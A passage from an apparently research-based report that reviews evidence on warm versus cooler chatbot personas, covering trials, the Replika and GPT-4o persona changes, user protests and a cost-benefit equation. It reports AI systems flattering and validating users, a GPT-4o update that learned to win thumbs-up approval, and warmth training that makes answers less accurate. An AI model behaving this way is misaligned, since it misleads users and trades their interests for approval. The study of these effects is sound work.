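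A very cold manner may also harm users. Participants in the British trial could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, and 44% did. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. A pessimistic manner can also do some harm. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked to chatbots about giving to charity, and those who got a pessimistic one felt worse and trusted it less. A lab that makes its chatbot less warm should check that it hasn't also made it pessimistic.

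### An engaging voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a team from MIT and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 981 adults who used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The team randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in sound and content. It also assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

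After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people with the engaging voice were 0.03 points less lonely than those using text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. People with the neutral voice were 0.04 points less lonely and 0.07 points less dependent than those using text. These differences are tiny, and they shrank or reversed among people who talked for longer each day.

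In this trial, automated classifiers found empathy in more of the text chatbot's messages (47%) than the engaging voice's (43%) or the neutral voice's (29%). Comparing the two voices is therefore a better test of warmth than comparing text with voice, and the two voices had almost the same results for loneliness. The engaging voice didn't appear to make people more dependent either, which is some reassurance for a lab that wants to keep its chatbot friendly.

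But adjusting for time is a weakness, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If a warm voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people who talked for equally long will miss some of that harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the researchers say holidays or the season could explain this.

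### Validation with the tone held constant

A warm chatbot often validates what people say, and validation can have effects of its own. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate these effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups for three weeks. In three of the groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal problems with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone.

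At the end, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would put a typical person in the affirming group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. They spent just as much time with other people. But by then the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask someone close to them.

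The researchers tested one possible explanation, that the affirming chatbot had turned people against their friends by taking their side in quarrels. In a separate study of 1,099 people, they found no increase in blame after one conversation. They think instead that the chatbot's effortless understanding raised the standard by which people judged their relationships. This fits the data, although satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The conversations were also deliberately about doubtful decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so ordinary use would probably have a smaller effect.

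In a shorter study of 391 people, those who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more emotionally supported (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more valued (by 0.73), but not better informed. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Yet over three weeks, it didn't improve people's emotional wellbeing any more than the neutral or challenging chatbots did.

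The trial can't completely separate validation from warmth. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers used a second pass of the model to remove validating language from its replies, which probably also made them sound cooler. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but among the other replies, more validation generally made a reply seem more sycophantic without making it seem warmer. Conflicts in personal relationships were an exception, where the most flattering replies did seem warmer. In most conversations, a lab could therefore probably remove the most excessive flattery without users finding the chatbot colder.

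### A chatbot that remembers the user

Personalisation might deepen users' attachment to a chatbot, since friends remember what we tell them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither.

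People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about the same amount in all three groups. Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness, on how friendly the chatbot seemed or on how many of its impossible suggestions people accepted. Kirk and colleagues also varied memory at random and found no effect on enjoyment or health, though people whose chatbot remembered them were slightly more likely to see it as a friend.

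There were two smaller signs of harm. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions (by 0.17 standard deviations), and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster. After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were also less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose chatbot had a profile were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend. That is only a guess, and without a group that used no chatbot we can't tell how much the conversations themselves contributed. Still, removing memory doesn't look like a powerful way for a lab to weaken unhealthy attachment.

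### Warmth and wrong answers

Warmth may also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. In a *Nature* study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of that study, reports a small training set of 1,617 conversations. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the test. Afterwards, they were 8.6 points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on trivia. When the user stated a false belief and also expressed an emotion, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the original models'.

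The researchers checked several explanations other than warmth. They tested whether the training had made the models less capable and found that scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. They also tested whether the training had weakened the models' safeguards and found that the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

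Their experiment with cold training is the most useful for a lab considering a cooler persona. Of the three models they retrained in a cold style, Llama-70b became slightly more accurate, while GPT-4o and Qwen-32b stayed about the same. Adding warmth had made the same models worse. A lab shouldn't assume that making a chatbot colder will make it more accurate, though it might recover some accuracy by removing warmth that its own training had added.

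The neutral training that Shi and colleagues used as a control lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores more than warm training did on most tests. Neutral training lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 0.27 and its score on trivia by 0.14, while warm training lowered them by 0.23 and 0.05.

They also tried training models to vary their tone by subject. The models were to be direct about mathematics, firm when a user pushed a false opinion, professional about medicine, and warm when someone needed emotional support. When they applied this to the large set of chatty conversations, Llama's score for honesty under pressure rose from 0.50 to 0.70, while uniform warmth lowered it to 0.42. But the varied tone did not improve empathy, even though the models were supposed to stay warm when giving emotional support. An AI judge's average rating of Llama's replies to people seeking counselling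 rose from 3.47 to 4.28 with uniform warmth, but fell to 3.36 with the varied tone.

Neither team tested the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-4o, the best-known model in the two studies, dates from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so warmth may now reduce accuracy less. Warmth might still affect whether a model contradicts someone who is upset, because that depends on more than knowledge.

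A friendly manner can also affect what people do with a wrong answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

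The odds of someone agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. If 40% of people would agree with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, doubling the odds means about 57% would agree with it from the warm one. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the answer or on how many questions they got right.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers, but people also seemed to agree more with the warm chatbot when it was right. That effect was nearly as large as the one for wrong answers, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may simply make a chatbot more persuasive. If so, warmth's overall effect on users depends on how often the chatbot is right, which in ordinary use is far more than half the time.

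The two harms could still compound each other. Suppose a neutral chatbot gives wrong answers to 20% of hard questions and people accept 40% of those, so they are misled 8% of the time. If warmth raised the error rate to 27.4% and acceptance to 57%, people would be misled 15.6% of the time. If it raised only acceptance, the figure would be 11.4%. These numbers combine separate experiments on different models, so they illustrate how the harms would interact but don't estimate their size in any real chatbot.

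### Surveys and heavy users

Some of the strongest claims for warm chatbots come from their users. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues, about 3% of users of the companion app Replika credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. At that rate, it would have helped 30,000 people among a million users, a benefit that would outweigh almost any estimate of the harm.

But a survey of current users leaves out people who gave up on the app and anyone who died. This self-selection makes any product look better than it is. Suicidal thoughts also often pass, so some of the 3% would have recovered without the app. Even if every answer was right, the survey compares having a companion with not having one. Some of those people might have been helped just as much by a less warm chatbot that answered at three in the morning. Their answers are a good reason to take the benefit seriously, but they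 don't show how much of it depends on warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite other recent surveys in which people who often had personal conversations with AI were more anxious and depressed, but note that it is unclear which caused which. Distress may lead people to use chatbots, which is called reverse causation. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them talk to a chatbot every night, compared with a tenth of the others. Then 100 of the 180 nightly users are lonely, or 56%, against 12% of everyone else, even if the chatbot has had no effect on anyone.

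The same problem can arise inside a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the four-week trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but a break-up in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

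Trials that assign the chatbot at random avoid this problem, and the British one found no effect of warmth on loneliness. This suggests that much of the link in surveys comes from lonely people seeking out chatbots, although five to ten minutes a day is too little to show what happens to the heaviest users. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, even in the short term. Both findings can be true, because talking to a chatbot could help a lonely person even if a warmer chatbot helps no more than a cooler one.

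### Which parts of warmth matter

A chatbot's warmth is made up of several habits, and a lab can change some without changing the others. The trials give a rough idea of what each habit does.

| Part of warmth | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly wording | Makes correct answers more persuasive, perhaps | Makes wrong answers more persuasive, and may make them more common |
| Validation of the user's views | People feel supported and understood | Less satisfaction with other people, and more inclination to ask the chatbot for advice |
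| Claims of feeling and attempts at closeness | More enjoyment and better mood, both fading | More sadness at parting and more demand for AI companionship |
| Memory of the user | Little measured | Slightly more disclosure and acceptance of suggestions |

Claims of feeling are in the same row as attempts at closeness because the British trial varied them together. The warm versions also made people more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. Claims of feeling are the more likely cause, and a lab could drop them while keeping the chatbot kind and interested. It is not known whether users would then enjoy it less.

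The biggest gap in the evidence is in the first row. None of these trials changed only the friendliness of the wording and measured wellbeing over several weeks. We can therefore still only guess how much users would lose if a chatbot dropped the kind words but kept the same honesty and distance.

### Who gains and who loses

Small average effects could hide large effects on a few people. A third of the participants in the British trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Younger people were more likely to have done so. People who use AI this way have the most to lose from a cooler persona, though they may also benefit most from it.

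The evidence on who is vulnerable is mixed. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who became attached to others easily, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier after four weeks. Those who had used companion apps before tended to become more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers looked at many traits, had no comparison group without a chatbot, and describe these findings as preliminary. Ibrahim and colleagues, who planned their comparisons in advance, provide better evidence. They found that the main effects of an affirming chatbot were no larger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. This suggests that excessive validation has a small effect on ordinary users as well as isolated ones.

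For wrong answers, trust matters more. In the experiment on checking, people who trusted chatbots were more likely to be right when the chatbot was right and more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. Those who knew more about how chatbots work were better at rejecting the chatbot's mistakes. Fact-checking was mostly habitual, with 82 of the 199 participants visiting ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. A warm chatbot's mistakes would therefore probably do the most harm to trusting people who never check.

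All of these trials recruited adults, so they can't show how warmth affects teenagers, who feature in several of the lawsuits. They are also too small to detect rare outcomes. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. At that rate, a trial of 2,028 people would include one or two such users in a given week. If a warm chatbot prevented suicide in one user in 10,000, or led one in 10,000 into a delusion, a trial of that size would most likely include nobody affected, and its averages would be unchanged.

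## What happened when companies cooled or withdrew a chatbot personality

The trials gave volunteers a new chatbot for a few weeks. They didn't test what happens when people lose a chatbot they have relied on for a year, as they can when a company changes its persona. Companies have made several such changes since 2023, usually for many users at once and on a known date. Each is a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange but can study by comparing people before and after it.

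| Date | Change | People affected | Main evidence about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play | All users, though longer-standing ones could get it back in March | Reddit posts |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it | Most ChatGPT users | OpenAI's own account |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | Most ChatGPT users, though paying ones soon got GPT-4o back | Social media posts |
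| September 2025 | ChatGPT began routing some emotional messages to other models | Users who raised sensitive topics | A self-selected survey |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Teenagers | Posts in online communities |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Paying users who still chose it | Posts on X |

### Replika and the loss of intimacy

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. A chatbot that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let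 people who had joined before February return to the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the weeks before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 in total to 63. Part of that increase came from people posting four times as often, but if the share of such posts had stayed the same, there would have been about 50 fewer of them. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

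Users do seem to have been reacting to this change in particular. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after a different Replika update in June 2023. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, and in 32 of them users blamed changes in the chatbot. But only 3,784 of about 2.5 million active users wrote the posts in the study. The data also stop at the end of February, before the feature returned, so they can't show how long the distress lasted.

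Removing a sexual feature is harsher than making a friendly assistant more reserved. De Freitas and colleagues tested a change closer to the second kind by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among those who read that nothing had changed. An option to return to the old version lowered the rating to 39 for the cold companion but raised it to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

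Even an improvement can feel like a loss. In another experiment, people who imagined a companion that understood language better gave a mourning score of 21, compared with 14 for no change. They were predicting their reactions, and people may cope better or worse than they expect. The imagined companion was also colder than most labs would deliberately build.

### The flattering update that passed its tests

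OpenAI made ChatGPT's persona cooler again when it withdrew its flattering update of April 2025. The episode is most useful as a lesson about testing, because the update had gone through several kinds of test before release.

At the time, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and some of personality. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do, although they included questions about suicide and health. Expert staff also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. Some of the staff who were uneasy about the new version were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

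The A/B test was the only one with ordinary users, and it was badly suited to catching flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the chatbot. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings in training the update, so it was judging the model partly on the approval the model had learned to win. A less flattering persona could fail the same test even if it was better for users.

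OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and to announce subtle changes as well as large ones. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

A change that is made and reversed within a week is a good opportunity to measure an effect, because little else has time to change. But OpenAI's account includes no figures on user distress during those days, so we don't know whether the flattering version caused crises or whether withdrawing it prevented any.

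### The two removals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Most users could no longer choose the old model. After an outcry, OpenAI restored it for Plus and Team subscribers on 9 August, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. Free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience, did not get it back, so for most people the lasting change came that August, with very little notice.

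It is unclear how far safety motivated the replacement. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, the replacement came while the press was reporting delusions among users. Wu says OpenAI also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

OpenAI later restored some of the warmth. It said in its January 2026 retirement notice that some paying users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could choose a style such as Friendly and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also planned to make replies less preachy and less cautious. But GPT-5.1 also left ChatGPT, on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

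OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Some business and education customers could use it inside customised chatbots until April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. The company said publicly that it was retiring the model because its replacements were ready and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

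With 800 million users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, and the Journal estimated that it could mean hundreds of thousands. The percentage also understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if they could, because only those paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If one user in 20 was a subscriber, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

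Some users believed GPT-4o had kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He may well be right, but we can't tell from one case whether a different model would also have helped him.

### Who protested, and about what

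The removals set off a protest under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% showed both. One person had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used it as a creative partner in a business and called the sudden loss "a huge blow".

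The 27% is a share of all the posts, including the nearly three fifths that matched none of Lai's ten categories. Among the posts that matched at least one, about two thirds showed attachment. Both figures are shares of posts, and only 381 accounts wrote them, so neither figure is the share of protesters who were attached, let alone the share of ChatGPT users.

Lai also found that being denied a choice seemed to change what people demanded. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts that used words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Talk of friendship and grief was about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice. This is suggestive, but complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right.

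The reaction may also have differed by language. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, most of them from X, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked or attacked the company. Naito attributes the gap to a stronger tendency in Japan to see the self as connected to others.

Naito's coding rule is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and posts of uncertain tone were more common in Japanese. The rule probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because Naito and the AI model that helped with the coding classified only 27 posts differently. But 74 Japanese posts chosen by keyword are weak evidence about Japanese users in general.

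Wu's August 2026 study covers a much longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Wu allowed up to two reasons per post, so the groups overlap.

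In 46% of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, people asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. They asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%, objected to routing, safety restrictions or other changes to the model's behaviour in 21%, and asked for compensation in only 1%. Many people therefore objected to how OpenAI made its decisions as well as to the result, so a warmer replacement would not have satisfied all of them.

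The exact percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model under discussion, classified the posts, and Wu had so far checked its reliability only at identifying reasons, using a sample of 200 posts. The accounts posted about ten times each on average, so a few very active people could heavily influence the totals.

### A survey of users with disabilities

Some users said GPT-4o had helped them cope with a disability. Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, analysed answers from 645 people, most of them current or former GPT-4o users. Among GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called it a significant or essential aid. Many had tried other models for the same purpose, and about 95% of them said none could adequately replace it. Of 78 autistic respondents, 90% said its predictable manner helped them process information and prepare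 for social situations.

The survey also asked current users to rate their wellbeing from 1 to 10 for three periods. People with a condition reported that their wellbeing rose by 4.1 points after they started using GPT-4o and fell by 4.1 points after 7 August 2025. For people without one, it rose by 3.0 and fell by 3.8. Taken literally, this means people without a condition ended up worse off than before they used the model, even though they still had access to it. Routing and fear of losing GPT-4o might have hurt them that much, but they gave all three ratings from memory in December, during a campaign to save the model. Anger at OpenAI could have lowered the last rating and raised the middle one.

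Duchesne and Xu recruited participants through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit group for complaints about ChatGPT. They disclose that they both belong to the #keep4o movement and use GPT-4o as an aid themselves. Some of their questions also favoured strong answers. The one about autism, for instance, did not let people say that the model helped a little.

In the survey, people who relied more on GPT-4o as an aid reported larger gains in wellbeing. The paper describes the strength of this relationship as comparable to the effect of antidepressants. This comparison is the weakest part of the paper, because the survey had nothing like a placebo group. It compares two answers from the same person, and anyone enthusiastic about GPT-4o would tend to give high answers to both.

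Of 421 current users asked about routing, 86% said they felt a need to censor themselves and 77% said they had begun to avoid personal or difficult topics. Almost half said that worry about routing had kept them from getting support they needed at a difficult moment (55% of people with a condition and 35% of the rest). The true rates among all users are surely lower, but these answers deserve more attention because a safety measure is less likely to detect people who hide their distress to avoid it. Critics of the antidepressant warnings similarly feared that frightened families would stop talking to doctors.

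### Character.AI's teenagers

In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure following the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by late November. It limited them to two hours a day until then. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users found the loss highly distressing.

Users' distress may depend on how they understand the change. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab study, many users think of the companion as separate from the company that runs it, so they can believe that it still exists but that the company has trapped or altered it. If they think the loss is reversible, they may spend a long time trying to restore the old personality instead of accepting that it is gone. The study drew on posts from five online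 communities, including one for Character.AI.

Such posts can't show how the ban affected teenagers as a group. Some may have moved to another chatbot with weaker safeguards, which would have harmed them, and others may have spent more time with friends, which would have helped. Teenagers who were happy to leave also had little reason to write about it.

### Nineteen changes compared

The broadest evidence on how users react comes from Do and colleagues, who listed 30 disruptive changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Half were made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the changes, they analysed seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. This design, an interrupted time series, was also used to study the antidepressant warnings. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa,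 to account for events that might affect mood across Reddit.

Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately after the changes. Several of the increases were larger when a change removed or severely restricted the features people used to keep up the relationship. This supports the concern that an abrupt withdrawal can upset people, and the comparison forums make it less likely that an unrelated event caused the increases.

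But the choice of events exaggerates how upsetting persona changes usually are, because Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly or if users lost the companion completely. The increases could also come partly from different people posting, since those who are upset have more reason to visit a forum that week. And we don't know whether or how closely forum posts about suicide track suicidal behaviour, just as drug poisonings were an uncertain proxy for suicide attempts.

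### A scripted test of three models

Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten fixed user messages. The users portrayed included a grieving person, a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the chatbot, and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each model, collecting 2,100 responses.

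An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
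| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

The two models differed much more in some conversations than they did on average. In the conversation with the 17-year-old, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-4o's crisis scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.26 compared with 1.03 for GPT-5-mini.

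GPT-5-mini, the newer model, did worse than GPT-4o when people asked for advice. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, while GPT-4o scored 9.68. Keeman and Keeman conclude that the newer model detects danger more reliably but sometimes says too much. A lab that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini would reduce the risk of missing danger but increase the risk of giving unsafe advice.

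The scoring system comes from a company founded by the first author, and no human raters checked its scores. The large gaps in crisis recognition are still some reason for concern about GPT-4o, since the same judge scored every model's answers to the same messages. The empathy result is less informative because all three models averaged almost 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

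### Why users and test scores can disagree

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments. A model whose replies vary more will occasionally produce an unusually moving one, and people tend to judge an experience by its peaks and its ending. This may be true, but their data hardly support it. The standard deviation of the empathy scores was only slightly higher for GPT-4o (0.73) than for GPT-5-mini (0.63), and it was higher still for o4-mini (0.81). They attribute o4-mini's lack of devoted fans to how few ordinary users talked to it.

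A simpler explanation is that the researchers and the users were comparing different things. The researchers told every model to be "warm, helpful, and honest", which could have hidden differences in how warm the models were without that instruction. They also used OpenAI's programming interface, without ChatGPT's own instructions, and tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 model that many people had noticed in August.

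A scripted conversation also has no shared history behind it. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o for a year had shared jokes and routines with it, and knew how it would respond to bad news. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people judge whether an artificial companion is still the same one partly by this shared history, and give some traits much more weight than others. The theory is about robots and is untested, but it fits what the protesters wrote. A new model could be as empathetic as GPT-4o towards someone it had never talked to and still feel like a stranger to a long-time user.

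Users may also have felt the loss of something that a clinical test doesn't measure. In the trials, people felt more valued by a chatbot that affirmed their views, although it did no more for their wellbeing. If GPT-4o's flattery helped people feel understood, they could have noticed a real change even if the judge was right that empathy remained. The protesters were the people most attached to the old model, so their reports don't show what a typical user noticed.

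### The missing follow-up

None of these studies tracked individual users' health before and after they lost a persona. The closest are Do and colleagues' two weeks of Reddit posts and the ratings that Duchesne and Xu's respondents gave from memory. Do and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Jaime Banks, who collected written responses from 58 users around the time the companion app Soulmate shut down. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Her study shows how people experienced the shutdown, but not how many became ill or how soon they recovered.

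The studies are even less informative about possible benefits. Someone whose delusion faded after losing access to GPT-4o would have had no reason to post under #keep4o, and might not have connected the two events. Researchers who studied the antidepressant warnings could at least count prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths in records kept for other purposes. For chatbots, the companies hold the most useful records. OpenAI knows which subscribers still chose GPT-4o in early 2026. It could measure how often they showed signs of distress before and after the model's retirement, and compare the change with that among similar subscribers who had already switched to other models.

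## Weighing rare severe harms against small losses to many users

A lab accused of harming its users usually has to act before anyone has measured either the harm or the value of the persona. If critics of the antidepressant warnings are right, people who were never in danger lost helpful treatment, which is a reason not to act hastily. Changing a persona could likewise take away something that helps users who were never in danger, though the comparison is much closer in some respects than in others.

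### How far the drug comparison holds

Both cases began with a rare, severe harm that was widely publicised. The evidence was stronger for the drugs, because placebo-controlled trials showed the added risk. But a lab can read what its chatbot told a person who later died, and no comparable record exists for a drug.

A persona change would probably affect more people outside its target group than the antidepressant warnings did. The warnings may have reduced treatment among older adults too, but most older adults who would have taken the drugs still took them. A change to a chatbot's default persona reaches all users at about the same time, including people who only ask it for recipes. Small losses among these users would also be hard to see. For example, people who found their evening chats a little duller had little reason to join the protests over GPT-4o.

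The comparison is weakest on the value of what people lose. Antidepressants helped some depressed young people in placebo-controlled trials, but warmth did not improve emotional health in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots. Critics of a cooler chatbot therefore can't yet claim as confidently as critics of the boxed warning that people lose something that works. A teenager who doesn't get a prescription may also get no treatment at all, whereas users can keep using a chatbot after it becomes cooler.

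Unlike a persona change, a boxed warning acts through doctors and families, who can resist it. A doctor can keep a patient on a drug that is working. A persona change reaches users directly, so both its intended and unintended effects are more certain. But the lab also controls the size of the change, whereas the FDA couldn't control how the press covered its warning.

A lab can test a change on some users and reverse it quickly, so its mistakes should do much less harm than a mistaken national warning. But restoring a persona won't undo a crisis caused by removing it.

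Finally, unlike the FDA, a lab is judging its own product, and it may earn more from a warm persona than from a cool one. Its claim that millions of people benefit from warmth may be right, but the lab has a financial reason to believe it.

### The balance as an equation

To compare a few deaths with a slight loss to millions of people, a lab needs a common unit. Health economists often use the healthy life-year, which is one year of life in full health. A year at half of full health counts as half. The net benefit of a persona change is then:

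Net benefit = (A − C) × L − d × N

- A is the number of severe harms the change averts.
- C is the number of severe harms it causes, for example by taking away support that was keeping someone safe.
- L is the number of healthy life-years lost in each severe harm.
- d is the average loss to each remaining user, in healthy life-years. It is negative if users gain on average.
- N is the number of users affected.

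As an example with invented numbers, suppose a cooler persona would prevent 50 deaths in a year and cause none, and each death prevented would save 40 years of healthy life. The benefit is 50 × 40, or 2,000 years of healthy life. If the change affects 20 million users, it does more good than harm only if the average user loses less than 2,000 ÷ 20,000,000, or 0.0001, of a year of healthy life, which is about 53 minutes.

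The loss can be in quality of life rather than length. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day, and the change makes those ten minutes a tenth less worthwhile. If we count that as losing one minute of healthy life a day, the total loss passes the 53-minute mark in the eighth week. If the user gets used to the new manner within a month, the total stays well below that.

The table shows how the answer depends on terms nobody has measured. All the numbers are invented, and every row assumes 20 million users and 40 life-years lost for each severe harm.

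| Severe harms averted | Severe harms caused | Average effect on other users over the year | Net healthy life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | None | +2,000 |
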